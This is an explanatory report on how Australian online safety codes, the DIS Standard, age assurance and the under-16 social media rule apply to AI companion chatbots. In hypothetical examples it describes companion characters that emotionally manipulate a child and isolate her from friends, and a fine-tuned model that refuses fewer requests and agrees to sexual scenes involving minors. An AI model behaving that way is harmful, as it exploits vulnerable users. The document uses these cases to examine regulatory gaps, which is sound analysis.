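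A multiplayer game comes under the messaging code, while a single-player game with an AI girlfriend is more likely to be a designated internet service. The maker of the single-player game could argue that it is classified entertainment and not a high impact generative AI service. That argument might well succeed unless the game mainly exists to generate restricted material. If it succeeded, the maker would have to take practicable steps to limit children's exposure to R18+ content, and child profiles or warning notices might be enough.

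Since 9 September 2026, app stores with a medium or high risk of adult downloads have also had to use age assurance and stop Australian children from downloading or buying apps rated 18+. eSafety's *Schedule 7* (2025) applies this duty to third-party apps, so it doesn't cover a store owner's own chatbot. The duty depends on the app's rating, so a child can still download a companion app rated below 18+, even if its terms of use forbid minors. Stores also have no control over versions that run in a web browser.

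### Three services compared

Suppose that three companies offer stand-alone chatbots in Australia: an erotic role-play app, a friendship app that forbids sexual content, and a general-purpose assistant.

The erotic app is the simplest case. Its purpose is to generate sexual descriptions, so it is automatically in Tier 1 for high impact sexually explicit material. It is also in Tier 1 for online pornography if explicit pictures are part of its main purpose. It still has to assess the other categories. In eSafety's view, a service like this should check users' ages before letting anyone in. Adults who pass can access the sexual content. The company must also meet the other Tier 1 duties, except that it doesn't have to take complaints about how it handled reports of the sexual material it exists to provide.

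The company's lawyers might dispute the word "predominant". If the company sells interactive romance stories, with explicit scenes as a paid extra, it could argue that the app's main purpose is storytelling. It would then assess its own risk, and even in Tier 1 it might need to check ages only before the explicit scenes. eSafety accepts such limited checks if the design can reasonably keep children away from the restricted part. Whether a 14-year-old may use the rest of the app could therefore depend on the company's business model.

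The friendship app's ban on sexual content is useful but does little to determine its obligations, because a rule in the terms of use doesn't stop a model from producing such content. If the app's filters make restricted outputs very unlikely in all five categories, it falls outside the high impact definition and has almost no further obligations under the codes. If they don't, it needs a tier for each category. It might be in Tier 3 for sexual descriptions and Tier 2 for self-harm, since its users talk about their feelings and a supportive character can end up agreeing with a dangerous idea. The company could then choose to block and test for self-harm material, and would need safety staff, a reporting tool and the other Tier 2 measures. It would not have to check ages or publish counselling contacts.

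eSafety could argue for Tier 1 if the app is popular with teenagers. The company would then have to check ages before anyone could use the service or generate self-harm material. That would be a strange result, because no reputable friendship app wants to offer encouragement of suicide as an adults-only feature. The realistic response would be to strengthen the filters and reassess the risk.

The assistant is the hardest to classify. It isn't designed as a companion, but the definition for stand-alone services doesn't require that. Its safeguards may be the best of the three, and the company will probably claim that its risk is immaterial. The regulator can reply by citing the guidance, which states that even general-purpose services with clear prohibitions typically carry some risk that users will get around them. Since most Australian children have used an assistant, even a low rate of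 failure could affect many of them. If the risk is more than immaterial, the company has to assign tiers like any other provider. If the company adds an adult mode that writes erotica, the assistant will probably be in Tier 1 for sexual descriptions, and the company will have to check users' ages before giving them access to that mode.

The code also treats "general purpose" services as automatically low-risk, but this category mainly covers informational and transactional websites and web browsers. A company could try to classify an assistant as general purpose on the basis that it is an educational or informational service, but not while the assistant meets the high impact definition.

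Once the assistant is moved into a messaging app, it becomes a feature of another service, and the special chatbot measures apply only if its designers meant it to simulate a friendship or romance. An ordinary assistant would not be covered, even if children confide in it every night. eSafety's guidance is not entirely clear, because one passage suggests that these measures cover any built-in generative AI capable of restricted outputs, and the next repeats the narrower definition. The registered text supports the narrower reading. A dispute over this point could affect far more children than any dispute over the erotic app.

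### What a compliant companion may still do

Even with excellent filters, the friendship app's character could tell a 12-year-old who says she has to go to bed that it will be miserable without her. It could tell her that her school friends don't understand her as it does, and praise her when she cancels plans to stay and talk. The operator can comply fully with the code while the app produces these replies every night, because none of them describes sex, encourages self-harm or promotes violence.

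The definitions widen the gap. For a chatbot on a social network or messaging service, simulating a relationship is one of the conditions for falling under the rules, but the chatbot's duties then depend only on the five categories. If the risk of restricted outputs is immaterial, the chatbot isn't legally an "AI companion chatbot feature", however possessive its character is.

The codes indirectly cover some relational behaviour. If a character tells a suicidal boy to join it in the next world, the reply may count as encouraging suicide, even if the wording is affectionate. A risk assessment should also consider a service's functions, and an operator could reasonably conclude that memory and romantic characters make restricted outputs more likely. An age check on entry to a Tier 1 app also keeps children away from everything in it, including flattery by the chatbot.

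This last protection applies only because the chatbot offers sexual content. A company that removes the explicit material can avoid the age check and keep its young users, and the code then puts no limit on how attached they become. Removing the material is a clear improvement for parents worried about pornography, but it doesn't help a child who has stopped seeing her friends.

The codes' design is defensible because a company can filter sexual descriptions more easily than insincere affection. "I missed you" might be harmless from a game character but manipulative from a companion that sends it at midnight to bring a child back. The difference often isn't clear from a single reply, and may depend on the pattern over weeks or on the company's aim. Parliament has since addressed emotional dependence separately, in the digital duty of care.

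## Rules against illegal outputs and the duty to test models

A companion app must also follow the eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), or DIS Standard, which deals with unlawful material and applies whatever the user's age. Even an adult who has passed every age check may not generate a sexual scene involving a child, and the company has to build its service to prevent it. If a company breaches a standard, eSafety can go straight to court for a penalty, whereas under a code it must first issue a direction to comply.

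### Which generative services it covers

The Standard defines a high impact generative AI service much as the code for stand-alone apps does, with the same exception for services whose controls make the risk immaterial, but it applies to different material. It covers services "capable of being used to generate synthetic high impact material", which means material that Australia's classifiers would probably refuse to classify or rate X18+ (for films and computer games) or Category 2 Restricted (for publications). X18+ films show actual sex between consenting adults. It is illegal to sell, hire, advertise or import material that has been refused classification.

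This threshold is higher than the one in the codes, which also count some R18+ material. The eSafety Commissioner's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) reasons that a service that can generate X18+ or refused material carries a greater risk of producing unlawful material, while one that can generate R18+ material doesn't necessarily. A service can therefore fall into the category because it can generate legal pornography, although the strictest duties concern only child sexual exploitation material (CSEM) and pro-terror material. This makes sense for companions, because a model that writes explicit scenes between adults may need only a different age in the character prompt to write an illegal one.

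Industry had some success in narrowing the category. In January 2024 the telecommunications body Communications Alliance raised "practical difficulties" with the draft duties on AI providers in its *Submission to Office of the eSafety Commissioner, Draft DIS and RES Standards* (2024). eSafety then clarified in *Post consultation changes to the DIS Standard* (2024) that a service is outside the definition if its controls make high impact outputs "unlikely". Its current guidance sets a stricter threshold, a "very low likelihood" of such outputs.

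The Standard doesn't mention companions, but its wording is broad enough to cover them. The eSafety Commissioner's *Fact sheet registration DIS Standard* (2024) gives "nudify" apps and pornography generators as examples, while a note in the industry's later *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025) names companion chatbots.

A generative service outside the category has to assess its own risk and choose a tier. A Tier 3 service has few duties beyond keeping records, giving eSafety documents on request and reporting changes that significantly raise the risk. Even a Tier 1 service has no express duty to test its model. As under the codes, a company with good filters can leave the category and then no longer has to check that the filters still work.

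### How it covers written role-play

The Standard defines CSEM to include offensive or exploitative descriptions, as well as depictions, of a person who "is, appears to be or is described as a child". The material must also be serious enough for the classifiers to refuse it. It doesn't need to contain a picture or involve a real child. If a user tells a character that she is 15 and starts a sexual scene, the chatbot's written reply can be CSEM. Classifiers consider literary and artistic merit, so a serious novel about abuse might be lawful, but merit would rarely make an erotic chat lawful.

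The definition may also cover an explicit reply to a real 14-year-old who plays herself in the scene, because the reply describes a child. If so, the reply is unlawful as well as age-restricted, and an age check is not enough.

Pro-terror material includes text that encourages a terrorist act or gives instructions for one. Material is exempt if its availability is reasonably part of public debate, entertainment or satire. An AI companion company could argue that all role-play is entertainment, but the argument would be weak if a character urged a user to attack a real building.

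### The duties on a high impact service

A high impact generative AI service doesn't need an initial risk assessment, because the Standard already treats it as risky. It does need one before a material change, unless the change will not increase the risk of unlawful material. It must also work out which safety features would minimise that risk, and include the most suitable ones. The Standard doesn't define "material change", but replacing the base model would surely be one.

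The terms of use must forbid users from soliciting, generating or storing unlawful material, and must let the company suspend or remove users who generate CSEM or pro-terror material. In a court case about enforcement of its terms, the company must produce evidence that it acted appropriately. These provisions are better suited to a user who misuses the chatbot than to a character that starts an illegal scene unprompted, because then there is no user to ban. The company must still remove such material once it knows about it and take appropriate action to stop the service generating it.

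The company must also detect and remove known pro-terror material and known child sexual abuse images and videos, meaning those that an expert body has verified and listed in a database. A new output can't match a database of old images, so the Explanatory Statement suggests that generative services can comply by checking what users upload. Checking uploads has almost no effect on written role-play.

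The main rules on outputs are in section 22. The company must deter and disrupt attempts to misuse the service, and it must also:

- prevent its generative features from producing CSEM or pro-terror material
- regularly review and test its models for the risk that they will be used to generate such material
- promptly adjust the models and add safeguards after a review or test
- automatically detect child sexual abuse material in training data, prompts and outputs, and act on it
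- make AI outputs distinguishable from other material, for example with embedded markers of their origin.

Users who look for images of child sexual abuse must see a warning. If a prompt contains terms associated with child sexual exploitation material, the output must come with information about reporting or support.

The Standard doesn't specify how often to test, how many prompts to try, what failure rate is acceptable or who should do the testing. Choosing a sample is also hard. The Standard refers to testing "models", but a companion's replies also depend on its character prompt and memory. A company could get good results from testing the bare model with short prompts, yet miss an illegal scene that appears after 200 messages with a romantic character. Testing the whole app would be sensible, since the company must prevent illegal outputs from the service's generative features.

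The company must give users a tool to report unlawful material the service has generated or could generate. It must investigate these reports, tell users the outcome, and refer unresolved complaints about its compliance to eSafety. If material indicates a serious and immediate threat to someone in Australia, the company must alert the police or report as the law otherwise requires. If it finds new CSEM, it must notify an expert body such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

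Since 22 December 2025, eSafety has been able to demand a compliance report from a company once a year. The report must state how much CSEM and pro-terror material the company identified, how it found the material, what it did in response, and any limits on its ability to find more. A count of zero could mean that the model is safe or that the company didn't check, and some of the companion companies eSafety questioned said they didn't check outputs. The Standard doesn't expressly require test results, but the company must supply evidence that its measures are appropriate.

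Services with at least a million monthly active users in Australia must also run a development programme to improve the detection and prevention of unlawful material. The programme has no minimum budget and can include joining industry groups or funding charities. Character.AI, with a reported 160,000 Australian users, is far below the threshold. The largest assistants might reach it, but their providers would probably argue that their safeguards exclude them from the category.

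### What "feasible" and "practicable" leave open

A company doesn't have to use a system or technology to detect known material if that is not "technically feasible" or "reasonably practicable". eSafety considers something technically feasible if current technology makes it possible, whatever it costs. To decide what is reasonably practicable, a company can weigh cost and difficulty against the severity of the harm. For example, a start-up with few users and a low risk of harm might not have to match uploads against a database yet. A company that relies on either exception must take appropriate alternative action, and eSafety can make it justify its decision in a report.

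Neither exception applies to section 22. The general duty to deter and disrupt allows some flexibility, because companies need to use technologies only where appropriate, given the risk and the service's scale and reach. But the specific duty to prevent CSEM and pro-terror outputs has no such qualification. On a literal reading, one illegal reply would show that the company's systems had failed to prevent it.

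eSafety's focus on systemic failures makes a penalty for a single reply unlikely. However, that is a policy on enforcement, and the Standard itself doesn't set a tolerable failure rate. eSafety has already relied on the duty to prevent such outputs, in a September 2025 warning to a "nudify" company, the eSafety Commissioner's *Formal Warning* (2025).

### Testing the model or checking the user

The operator of an erotic role-play app can meet its central duty under the age-restricted code through age checks alone. Age checks are not enough under the Standard, because child sexual exploitation material (CSEM) is illegal for adults too. Of the two rules, therefore, only the Standard requires model testing for this app.

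Unlike an age check, a model test depends on the model, prompts and filters in use at the time, so the company has to repeat it whenever any of these change. Age checks require adults to give up some privacy, while most of the burden of testing falls on the company.

The Standard's testing duty covers only child sexual exploitation material and pro-terror material, so it doesn't fill the gap the code leaves on self-harm. Neither the Standard nor the code specifically requires a company that relies on age checks to test whether its model encourages adults to kill themselves.

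### Sites that distribute models

Many companion developers don't train their own models. They can download one from a model distribution platform, which the Standard defines as a service that makes machine learning models available and lets users upload them. The category includes general code-sharing sites that also host models. As under the codes, such a site is never a high impact generative AI service.

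The site's terms must require anyone who uploads a model to have taken appropriate steps to minimise the risk that people will use it to generate CSEM or pro-terror material. The eSafety Commissioner's *eSafety action prevents services 'nudifying' Australian school children* reports that Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, added this requirement to its terms after eSafety raised compliance concerns. If a site learns that someone has used one of its models to generate such material, it must take appropriate action, such as limiting access to the model. According to the Explanatory Statement, the site's right to remove a model is also meant to cover misuse after download.

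The site must also deter and disrupt misuse of its service, accept complaints about what its models generate, and tell eSafety on request how many models broke its rules on CSEM and pro-terror material. It doesn't have to test the models. Removing a model from the site doesn't delete copies that people have already downloaded. If someone runs a copy privately on a laptop, no company is providing that chatbot, so none has to test it.

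### One companion, several suppliers

Suppose a companion app uses an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained weights for anyone to download. A hobbyist has fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on romantic dialogue so that it stays in character and refuses fewer requests, then uploaded the result to a model-sharing site. A third company runs this version on its servers, and the app sends each conversation there and displays the reply.

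| Participant | Main duties under the Standard | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Companion app | All the duties of a high impact generative AI service | Character, memory, filters, choice of model and supplier |
| Company that runs the model | Keep records, give eSafety documents on request, report riskier changes | The version it runs, filters on its servers, which customers it accepts |
| Hobbyist | Probably none directly, but he must follow the site's terms | The training of new versions |
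| Model-sharing site | Terms, complaints, deterrence, action on misused models | Whether the model stays on the site |
| Original developer | Probably none for publishing the weights, apart from the site's terms if it uploads them | Future releases |

The company that runs the model has few duties because the Standard, like the code, treats it as a low-risk enterprise service. Yet the company could filter every reply or replace the model for all its customers at once.

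Suppose the app's testers find that a 16-year-old character sometimes agrees to a sexual scene. The app must promptly reduce the risk. It can reject character descriptions with ages under 18, screen replies before it displays them, or switch to another model. It can't inspect the hobbyist's training data unless he shares it. In that case the Standard, like the code, lets the app rely on the safeguards it controls. The Explanatory Statement gives almost the same example, of a service that uses a modified version of someone else's model. But the allowance should be narrower for an open-weight model, because the app could download the weights and retrain them, or pay someone to do it.

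A week after the app's developer fixes the problem, the company that runs the model might replace it with a compressed version that is cheaper to run and behaves slightly differently. If the model company expects the change to significantly raise the risk of high impact material, it must tell eSafety, but the Standard doesn't require it to tell the app's developer. The developer's test results would then describe a model the app no longer uses. To avoid this, the developer needs a contract that guarantees notice of changes, or has to test often enough to notice them.

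It is reasonable to make the app's provider responsible, since it chooses the characters and every reply passes through the app. But the hobbyist made the model more compliant, and the Standard applies to him mainly through the sharing site's terms. If he offered the model on his own website and didn't let others upload models there, his website wouldn't be a model distribution platform, and he would have to assess its risk himself.

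## Age checks and the national trial

A companion company that restricts access instead of filtering outputs has to find out which of its users are under 18, but many users have given it little more than an email address. Age assurance is the codes' term for any method of establishing a user's age or age range. The federal government paid for a national trial of these methods before the codes took effect, and eSafety encourages companies to consult the findings.

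### Verification, estimation and inference

Information Age (2025), the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, sorts the methods into three types:

| | Verification | Estimation | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | A date of birth from an official document or trusted record | A face, a voice or hand movements | Facts about someone's life or online activity, such as a school year or the age of an account |
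| What comes out | An age, or a yes or no | A probable age, or a yes or no | A likely age range, or a yes or no |
| Who may hold the data | The checking company and whoever issued the record | The checking company, or only the user if the check runs on the user's own device | The service itself, or a bank, school or phone company |
| How it errs | The date belongs to someone else, or the user has no documents | The user looks older or younger than she is | The facts are wrong, out of date or open to another explanation |

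Mistakes in age verification arise when the provider has to decide whether a document is genuine and belongs to the user. After that, calculating the user's age from the date of birth is simple arithmetic.

Age estimation uses a model trained on many faces of known age to estimate a person's age from their face, without a name or a document. The estimate is nearly always a little wrong, so the company has to decide how much error to allow for.

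Inference depends on the quality of the reasoning. Electoral enrolment suggests that somebody is an adult, for example, but Australians can enrol at 16.

Services often combine these methods. A user whose estimated age is well above the limit gets in, but one whose estimate is close to it must pass a second check, usually with a document. The range of estimates that triggers the second check is called the buffer.

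### How the trial worked

The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that audits and certifies age-check products, ran the Age Assurance Technology Trial for the communications department. The company's main report, *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* (2025), covers 48 vendors. The trial included the three types of check, combinations of them, parental controls, and parental consent.

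The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part B* (2025) describes the trial's methods. Between 1,250 and 1,300 people took part at 11 schools in five states and territories. Mystery shoppers also tried the products and commented on how easy they were to use. Where a vendor's system allowed it, the team ran automated tests with facial images of people of known age. The team did not do full security testing or try the systems in very poor light.

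The trial's best-known finding is that age assurance can be done in Australia "privately, efficiently and effectively". This finding is about the technology as a whole. The Age Check Certification Scheme did not set out to determine whether each product works, and it left policymakers to decide what level of accuracy is acceptable. A company therefore can't cite the trial as proof that the product it has bought is good enough.

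Age verification did well in the trial, where the best systems wrongly rejected 3.07% of eligible mystery shoppers and wrongly accepted 2.95% of ineligible ones. Several providers could not check whether a document had been reported lost or stolen, because they had no live connection to government records.

### Errors near 16 and 18

Facial age estimation did much worse close to the age limits. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) draws on about 28,000 tests of facial images. It measures accuracy mainly by mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and true age in either direction. The best systems had a mean absolute error of 1.3 to 1.5 years. Across the systems tested, the error was 2.15 years for people aged 16 and 17 and 2.41 years for those aged 18 to 20.

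The most detailed results near the ages that matter here are for a threshold of 16, from six providers:

| True age | Share accepted as 16 or over | Mean absolute error (years) | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% | 3.0 | 1,438 |
| 13 | 38% | 2.8 | 1,245 |
| 14 | 59% | 2.9 | 1,329 |
| 15 | 73% | 3.0 | 374 |
| 16 | 86% | 2.7 | 770 |
| 17 | 91% | 2.4 | 901 |
| 18 | 98% | 2.3 | 1,987 |
| 19 | 94% | 2.2 | 2,084 |

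On average, these systems let in nearly three-quarters of the 15-year-olds they should have stopped. The text accompanying the table covers only the eligible teenagers whom the systems turned away. It gives rejection rates of 8.5% at age 16 and 2.6% at 17, but the table gives 13.9% and 8.7%.

The errors also tend towards overestimating age. If the systems had guessed too low as often as too high, fewer than half of the 15-year-olds would have passed. Most 14-year-olds passed too, so the typical estimate for them was more than a year too high, unless the vendors had set their systems to favour acceptance. An average overestimate of roughly two years would fit the figures for 14- and 15-year-olds.

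There is no equivalent table for 18, the age that matters under the codes. The Age Check Certification Scheme reports only that most systems accepted at least 92% of eligible adults when they required an estimate of 19 or more, and that false acceptances approach zero once the estimate reaches 21 or 22. Its similar claim about younger children is hard to believe, because it describes 11- and 12-year-olds as "reliably rejected" at a threshold of 13 when its results show that the systems accepted 47% of the 11-year-olds and 63% of the 12-year-olds.

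### A worked example at 18

A simple model can approximate the missing figures. Suppose a companion app uses one of the better systems, with a mean absolute error of 1.5 years, and the system's errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. The standard deviation, which measures the spread of the errors, is then the mean absolute error multiplied by √(π/2), about 1.25, which gives roughly 1.9 years.

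A girl who has just turned 16 passes a threshold of 18 if the system overestimates her age by at least two years. Two years is a little more than one standard deviation of the system's error, so this happens about 14% of the time. If the app requires an estimate of 20, the overestimate has to be at least four years, and her chance of passing falls to about 2%.

This improvement means that more adults have to take a second check. Somebody who has just turned 19 now passes only if the system overestimates their age by a year or more, so about 70% of 19-year-olds need one. With a threshold of 21, which the Age Check Certification Scheme uses as an example, the figure is about 86%. Companion services with many users in their late teens would send most of them for a document check or something similar.

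The trial's own averages are less favourable. The standard deviation was 2.9 years for 16-year-olds and 2.4 for 19-year-olds. The last row of the table below adds an assumed overestimate of two years.

| Assumptions | 16-year-olds who pass at 18 | 16-year-olds who pass at 20 | 19-year-olds sent to a second check at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error of 1.5 years, centred on zero | 14% | 2% | 70% |
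| Trial's average spread, centred on zero | 24% | 8% | 66% |
| Trial's average spread, two-year overestimate | 50% | 24% | 34% |

These figures are calculations, not trial results. They assume that everyone has just had a birthday and that errors follow a bell curve, which real errors may not. Still, they show how much the outcome depends on the product, since the same buffer stops nearly all 16-year-olds in the first row and lets through about a quarter in the last. A company therefore needs to know the direction and spread of a system's errors as well as their average size. *Measurement of Age Assurance Technologies*, from the UK privacy regulator (the ICO), makes part of this point by recommending that mean absolute error and standard deviation be used together.

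The second check makes mistakes too. Suppose that every 16-year-old estimated to be under 20 then takes a document check that wrongly accepts 3% of them. In the most favourable case, the two checks together would admit nearly 5% of 16-year-olds, most of them through the document check, so raising the estimation threshold further would hardly help.

### Skin tone, sex and ethnic background

The trial grouped people by skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use. The mean absolute error was 2.55 years for the lightest group, 2.60 for the middle group and 3.01 for the darkest. The Age Check Certification Scheme considered these differences acceptable under its adaptation of the four-fifths rule, a US test for discrimination. The adapted rule allows each group's error to be up to 25% above the average. The darkest group's error was 11% above the average and 18% above the lightest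 group's.

This is a weak test for an age limit, because a child either gets in or doesn't. The relevant measure is whether the systems wrongly accept or reject some groups more often than others. The trial's methods included that comparison and classed a gap of more than four percentage points in false acceptances as high bias. The report on estimation doesn't give those rates by skin tone, although it mentions more false acceptances among users with darker skin and suggests further analysis.

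The Guardian analysed the trial data and found age estimation less accurate for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. Young people from these groups were more likely to be wrongly judged old enough, and older people were more likely to be mistaken for children. The trial's main report found no substantial difference for Indigenous Australians. The volume on estimation is more cautious and says the samples for such subgroups were too small.

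That volume gives no figures by sex. One passage describes lower accuracy for "female-presenting individuals" near the age thresholds, and another describes acceptable parity by gender. An AI companion company with many young women users can't tell from this how often a system would misjudge their ages.

### Was the trial independent?

The Age Check Certification Scheme earns its income from the industry it was assessing. Its report lists its own audits or certification among the credentials of five vendors. It also let vendors review their individual test reports, and published each report only after the vendor had agreed with how it represented the system and the findings. In its defence, the scheme points to an ethics committee, an impartiality panel and rules on conflicts of interest, and says the vendor review was a check on accuracy. But the ethics committee's members came mainly from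 the organisations running the trial. The scheme also published data tables and anonymised test logs, which made it easier for outsiders to challenge the claims about bias.

Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales, provided outside review. The report says he validated the approach, methods and testing, but his published statement covers only the proposal. He had asked the team to pay attention to sample sizes for minority groups and was satisfied with the revised plan, though the samples were still inadequate.

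The team also left two providers out of the results for the 16 threshold because their consistently poor performance would have skewed the figures "unfairly". The exclusion is defensible if the question is whether age estimation can work at all, but it makes the table less useful to a parent or regulator who wants to know how a vendor chosen from the market would perform. The results were poor even without those two providers.

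Sample size is also a problem in the main results. The team counted tests, not children, and several systems could test the same face. If all six providers tested the same 15-year-olds, the 374 tests came from only about 60 children. The published margins of error treat every test as independent, so they probably make the results look more precise than they are.

Vendors' claims also deserved more scepticism. The trial found them "generally substantiated", but its profile of one vendor, IDMission, gives the system's error as less than a year and then reports an error of more than 4.5 years in testing. Other systems did better. Yoti's, for instance, had mean errors under two years for ages 13 to 20. The trial is much stronger evidence that good systems exist than that a typical one can tell a 16-year-old from an adult.

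### Privacy and the records that remain

The most common objection to age checks is that they make adults hand over sensitive data to protect children. An operator can limit the exposure by having a separate company do the check and return only a yes or no. Two vendors in the trial could estimate age on the user's device, so the image never left it. Most estimation vendors deleted images immediately.

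According to the Age Check Certification Scheme, a minority of age-estimation vendors kept facial images to audit accuracy, numerical descriptions of faces, or records of how close a user's estimated age was to the limit. A minority of age-verification vendors kept full document or biometric data for every user. Some vendors were building tools so that police, regulators or coroners could later retrace how a person had proved their age. The Scheme thought these companies were guessing at what regulators might one day want, because nobody had told them.

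The government emphasised the more reassuring findings. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases age assurance technology trial findings* credited the providers with a strong understanding of the importance of privacy. Both descriptions can be true, but users have no practical way to tell whether their own provider is careful with privacy.

eSafety answered the vendors' uncertainty in December 2025, four months after the trial report. The eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025) makes clear that companies need not keep personal information as a record of individual checks to show that they comply. They should collect as little as they can, and the codes do not require them to verify anyone's real identity. A company that keeps passport scans can no longer plausibly say that it is doing so for eSafety's benefit.

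eSafety's broader reply is that privacy and online safety are compatible. The technology supports this, since a well-designed check can prove that someone is over 18 without revealing anything else. It doesn't follow that people will trust it. In research for the communications department, participants had little trust in services and worried about the security of their information.

### What counts as appropriate

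Operators that have to check ages, such as those of erotic role-play apps, must use "appropriate" age assurance. Examples in the codes are photo identification, facial age estimation, credit card checks, digital identity wallets, confirmation by a parent, and AI that estimates age from relevant data. An operator can also rely on a check by someone else, such as an app store that passes on an age signal.

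Asking users for a date of birth doesn't count as an age check on its own, because the only evidence is the user's word. A 14-year-old who wants to get in can easily work out which date to enter. Terms that forbid children have the same weakness, and some children in eSafety's survey had used adults-only companions despite them.

Confirmation by a parent is useful only if the service establishes that the person confirming is a parent, rather than the child or an older friend. It also requires parents to be involved, and many don't know that their child uses an AI companion.

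eSafety hasn't set a minimum accuracy. The eSafety Commissioner expects each company to choose an acceptable error rate in light of its risks and users, set a suitable buffer and avoid blocking adults unreasonably. This flexibility makes sense while the technology is changing, but it leaves the hardest decision to the company. One erotic app might require an estimate of 18 and another an estimate of 21, and the guidance has no number that settles which is right. On the trial's evidence, the first would be difficult to defend.

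International standards for age checks were incomplete as of March 2026. The general framework had been published, but the parts on technical methods and on comparing systems were still drafts, according to Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation adoption puts pressure on ecosystem*.

eSafety thinks a service that accepts only government identification will probably fail the fairness test, because some people have no documents or can't safely use them. It wants companies to offer a choice of methods, test them on different groups of Australians and let users challenge a decision. It also wants a person to oversee those reviews, and users who object to have an alternative to showing government identification.

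Companies must also take reasonable steps to stop users from getting around the checks. The trial report describes the estimation systems as fairly resistant to deception but doesn't give the share of attempts that succeeded. The adults-only figures from eSafety's survey don't measure how well the new checks work either, because the fieldwork ended just before the checks became compulsory for companions. Repeating the survey would give a first indication. Companies' own error rates should eventually appear in their compliance reports to eSafety, but providers of stand-alone apps don't have to submit any before March 2027.

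### Age checks on a private conversation

A pornography site records what a visitor watched, while an AI companion company may also have conversations that reveal that he is lonely, what he thinks of his wife and whether he has considered suicide. If the company stores his passport or a picture of his face with those conversations, a single breach could expose all of it under his name.

Many companion accounts are already identifiable through an email address or payment details, but age checks can make this risk worse. The operator can avoid most of the extra harm by never receiving the document or image. If a separate provider does the check, it still has to delete the document, or at least the link, because anyone who obtains both companies' records could otherwise match them using a shared transaction code. Records can also outlast the company that made the privacy promises, a practical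 concern since Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

A companion company might try to avoid documents and face scans by inferring age from users' conversations. The codes refer to AI that estimates age from "relevant data inputs", a phrase that seems broad enough to allow this. Few services have better data for the purpose, because children mention their teachers, exams and bedtimes without being asked.

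But role play makes that material unreliable. An adult may spend weeks as a schoolboy wizard, and a 15-year-old may present herself as a 30-year-old lawyer. Even outside role play, a teacher will talk about Year 9 homework. The system has to separate facts about the user from facts about the character, and the trial's error rates for estimating age from faces can't be used to predict how often it would succeed.

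It also needs time, because a new user has no history, and a child could receive a restricted reply in the first few minutes, before the system has enough evidence. The operator could treat every new user as a child until then, but it would need filters that work. The code lets operators choose between blocking material and checking ages, but such an app would need to do some of both.

Inferring a user's age from chats requires no new data, and eSafety accepts that a service may use information it already holds to conclude that someone is over 18, if the law allows that use. But the service would be searching every user's most private messages for signs of age, and eSafety strongly encourages companies to avoid handling sensitive personal information. Many adults would probably prefer a brief face scan by a separate company that deletes the image.

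When an age check makes a mistake, the operator may end up collecting identity documents after all. If the system mistakes a 24-year-old for a child, she will want to appeal, and the quickest proof may be her driver's licence. Unless the operator sends her to a separate provider and keeps only the result, it will have her licence as well as her conversations.

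## The under-16 social media rule and where chatbots fall

Australia's minimum age for social media accounts does not apply to most AI companions. Since 10 December 2025, certain platforms have had to take reasonable steps to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts. Parliament added this duty to the Online Safety Act in 2024 as section 63D, according to an explanatory statement on the Federal Register of Legislation (2025).

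The Age-Restricted Material Codes keep certain kinds of material from everyone under 18. The minimum age rule bars children under 16 from having social media accounts, however harmless the content. A 16-year-old may open an Instagram account, but a chatbot still shouldn't give her sexual role-play. Only platforms can face penalties, not children or their parents.

### The legal test

A service is an age-restricted social media platform if it meets all five of the conditions in eSafety's *Social media age restrictions* and no exemption applies:

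1. It exists only, or to a significant extent, so that end-users can socialise with each other online.
2. End-users can link to, or interact with, some or all of the other end-users.
3. End-users can post material.
4. It has a "recommender feature", a "logged-in feature" or both.
5. End-users in Australia can access or receive material on it.

The Minister for Communications added the fourth condition in March 2026 to aim the rule at addictive or otherwise harmful design. A recommender feature is an algorithm that selects content for an account. The Department of Infrastructure's *Social media minimum age* lists three kinds of logged-in feature: endless feeds, feedback such as like counts, and time-limited posts such as disappearing stories. eSafety reassessed the platforms it had already named and didn't change its view of any.

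The Minister's rules exempt services whose sole or primary purpose is messaging, email or calls, online gaming with other users, sharing information about products, professional networking, education, or supporting users' health. Some services that schools and health care providers use to communicate with students and patients are also exempt. A service can fall under the rule if social interaction is a significant purpose, but most exemptions depend on its main purpose. A platform where children spend hours chatting can therefore stay exempt if it is mainly for gaming.

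Each company decides for itself whether the rule covers it. eSafety's *Social media 'ban' or delay FAQs* explains that the regulator has no formal role in declaring which services are age-restricted, but its view determines where it uses its enforcement powers. The regulator considers a service's features and how people actually use it, as well as what the company says the service is for.

### Three kinds of chatbot

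The under-16 rule has different results for a private companion app, a companion app where users also share and discuss characters, and a chatbot inside a social network.

| Condition | Private companion | Companion with a public feed | Chatbot inside a social network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction between users is a significant purpose | No | Depends on actual use | Yes, for the network |
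| Users can link to or interact with each other | No | Yes, if they can follow or comment | Yes |
| Users can post material | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Recommender or logged-in feature | Perhaps, if it recommends characters | Very likely | Yes |
| Available in Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Likely result | Outside the rule | Uncertain | Under-16s can't have the account |

A private companion app fails the first condition if "end-user" means a natural person here, as it does in the industry codes, because the user is the only person in the conversation. The fourth condition wouldn't fit well either. It refers to feeds, likes and disappearing posts, but a companion keeps people talking mainly through its memory and apparent affection.

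An app is harder to classify if it has a public feed where users publish characters, follow one another and comment on screenshots of their chats. Such an app meets the second and third conditions, and probably the fourth. Whether it meets the first depends on how much of its use is social. If nearly everyone ignores the comments and talks to the characters, interaction between users is probably not a significant purpose. Publishing a character for strangers to talk to is also closer to posting material than to interacting with them. The case for coverage would be much stronger if the app had group chats in which several people and a character talk together.

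A company in this position could fall outside the rule by removing the comments and group chats. Its younger users would then keep their private relationship with the chatbot but lose contact with other people on the service. That would be an odd outcome for a child safety law, but it follows from a test based on interaction between users.

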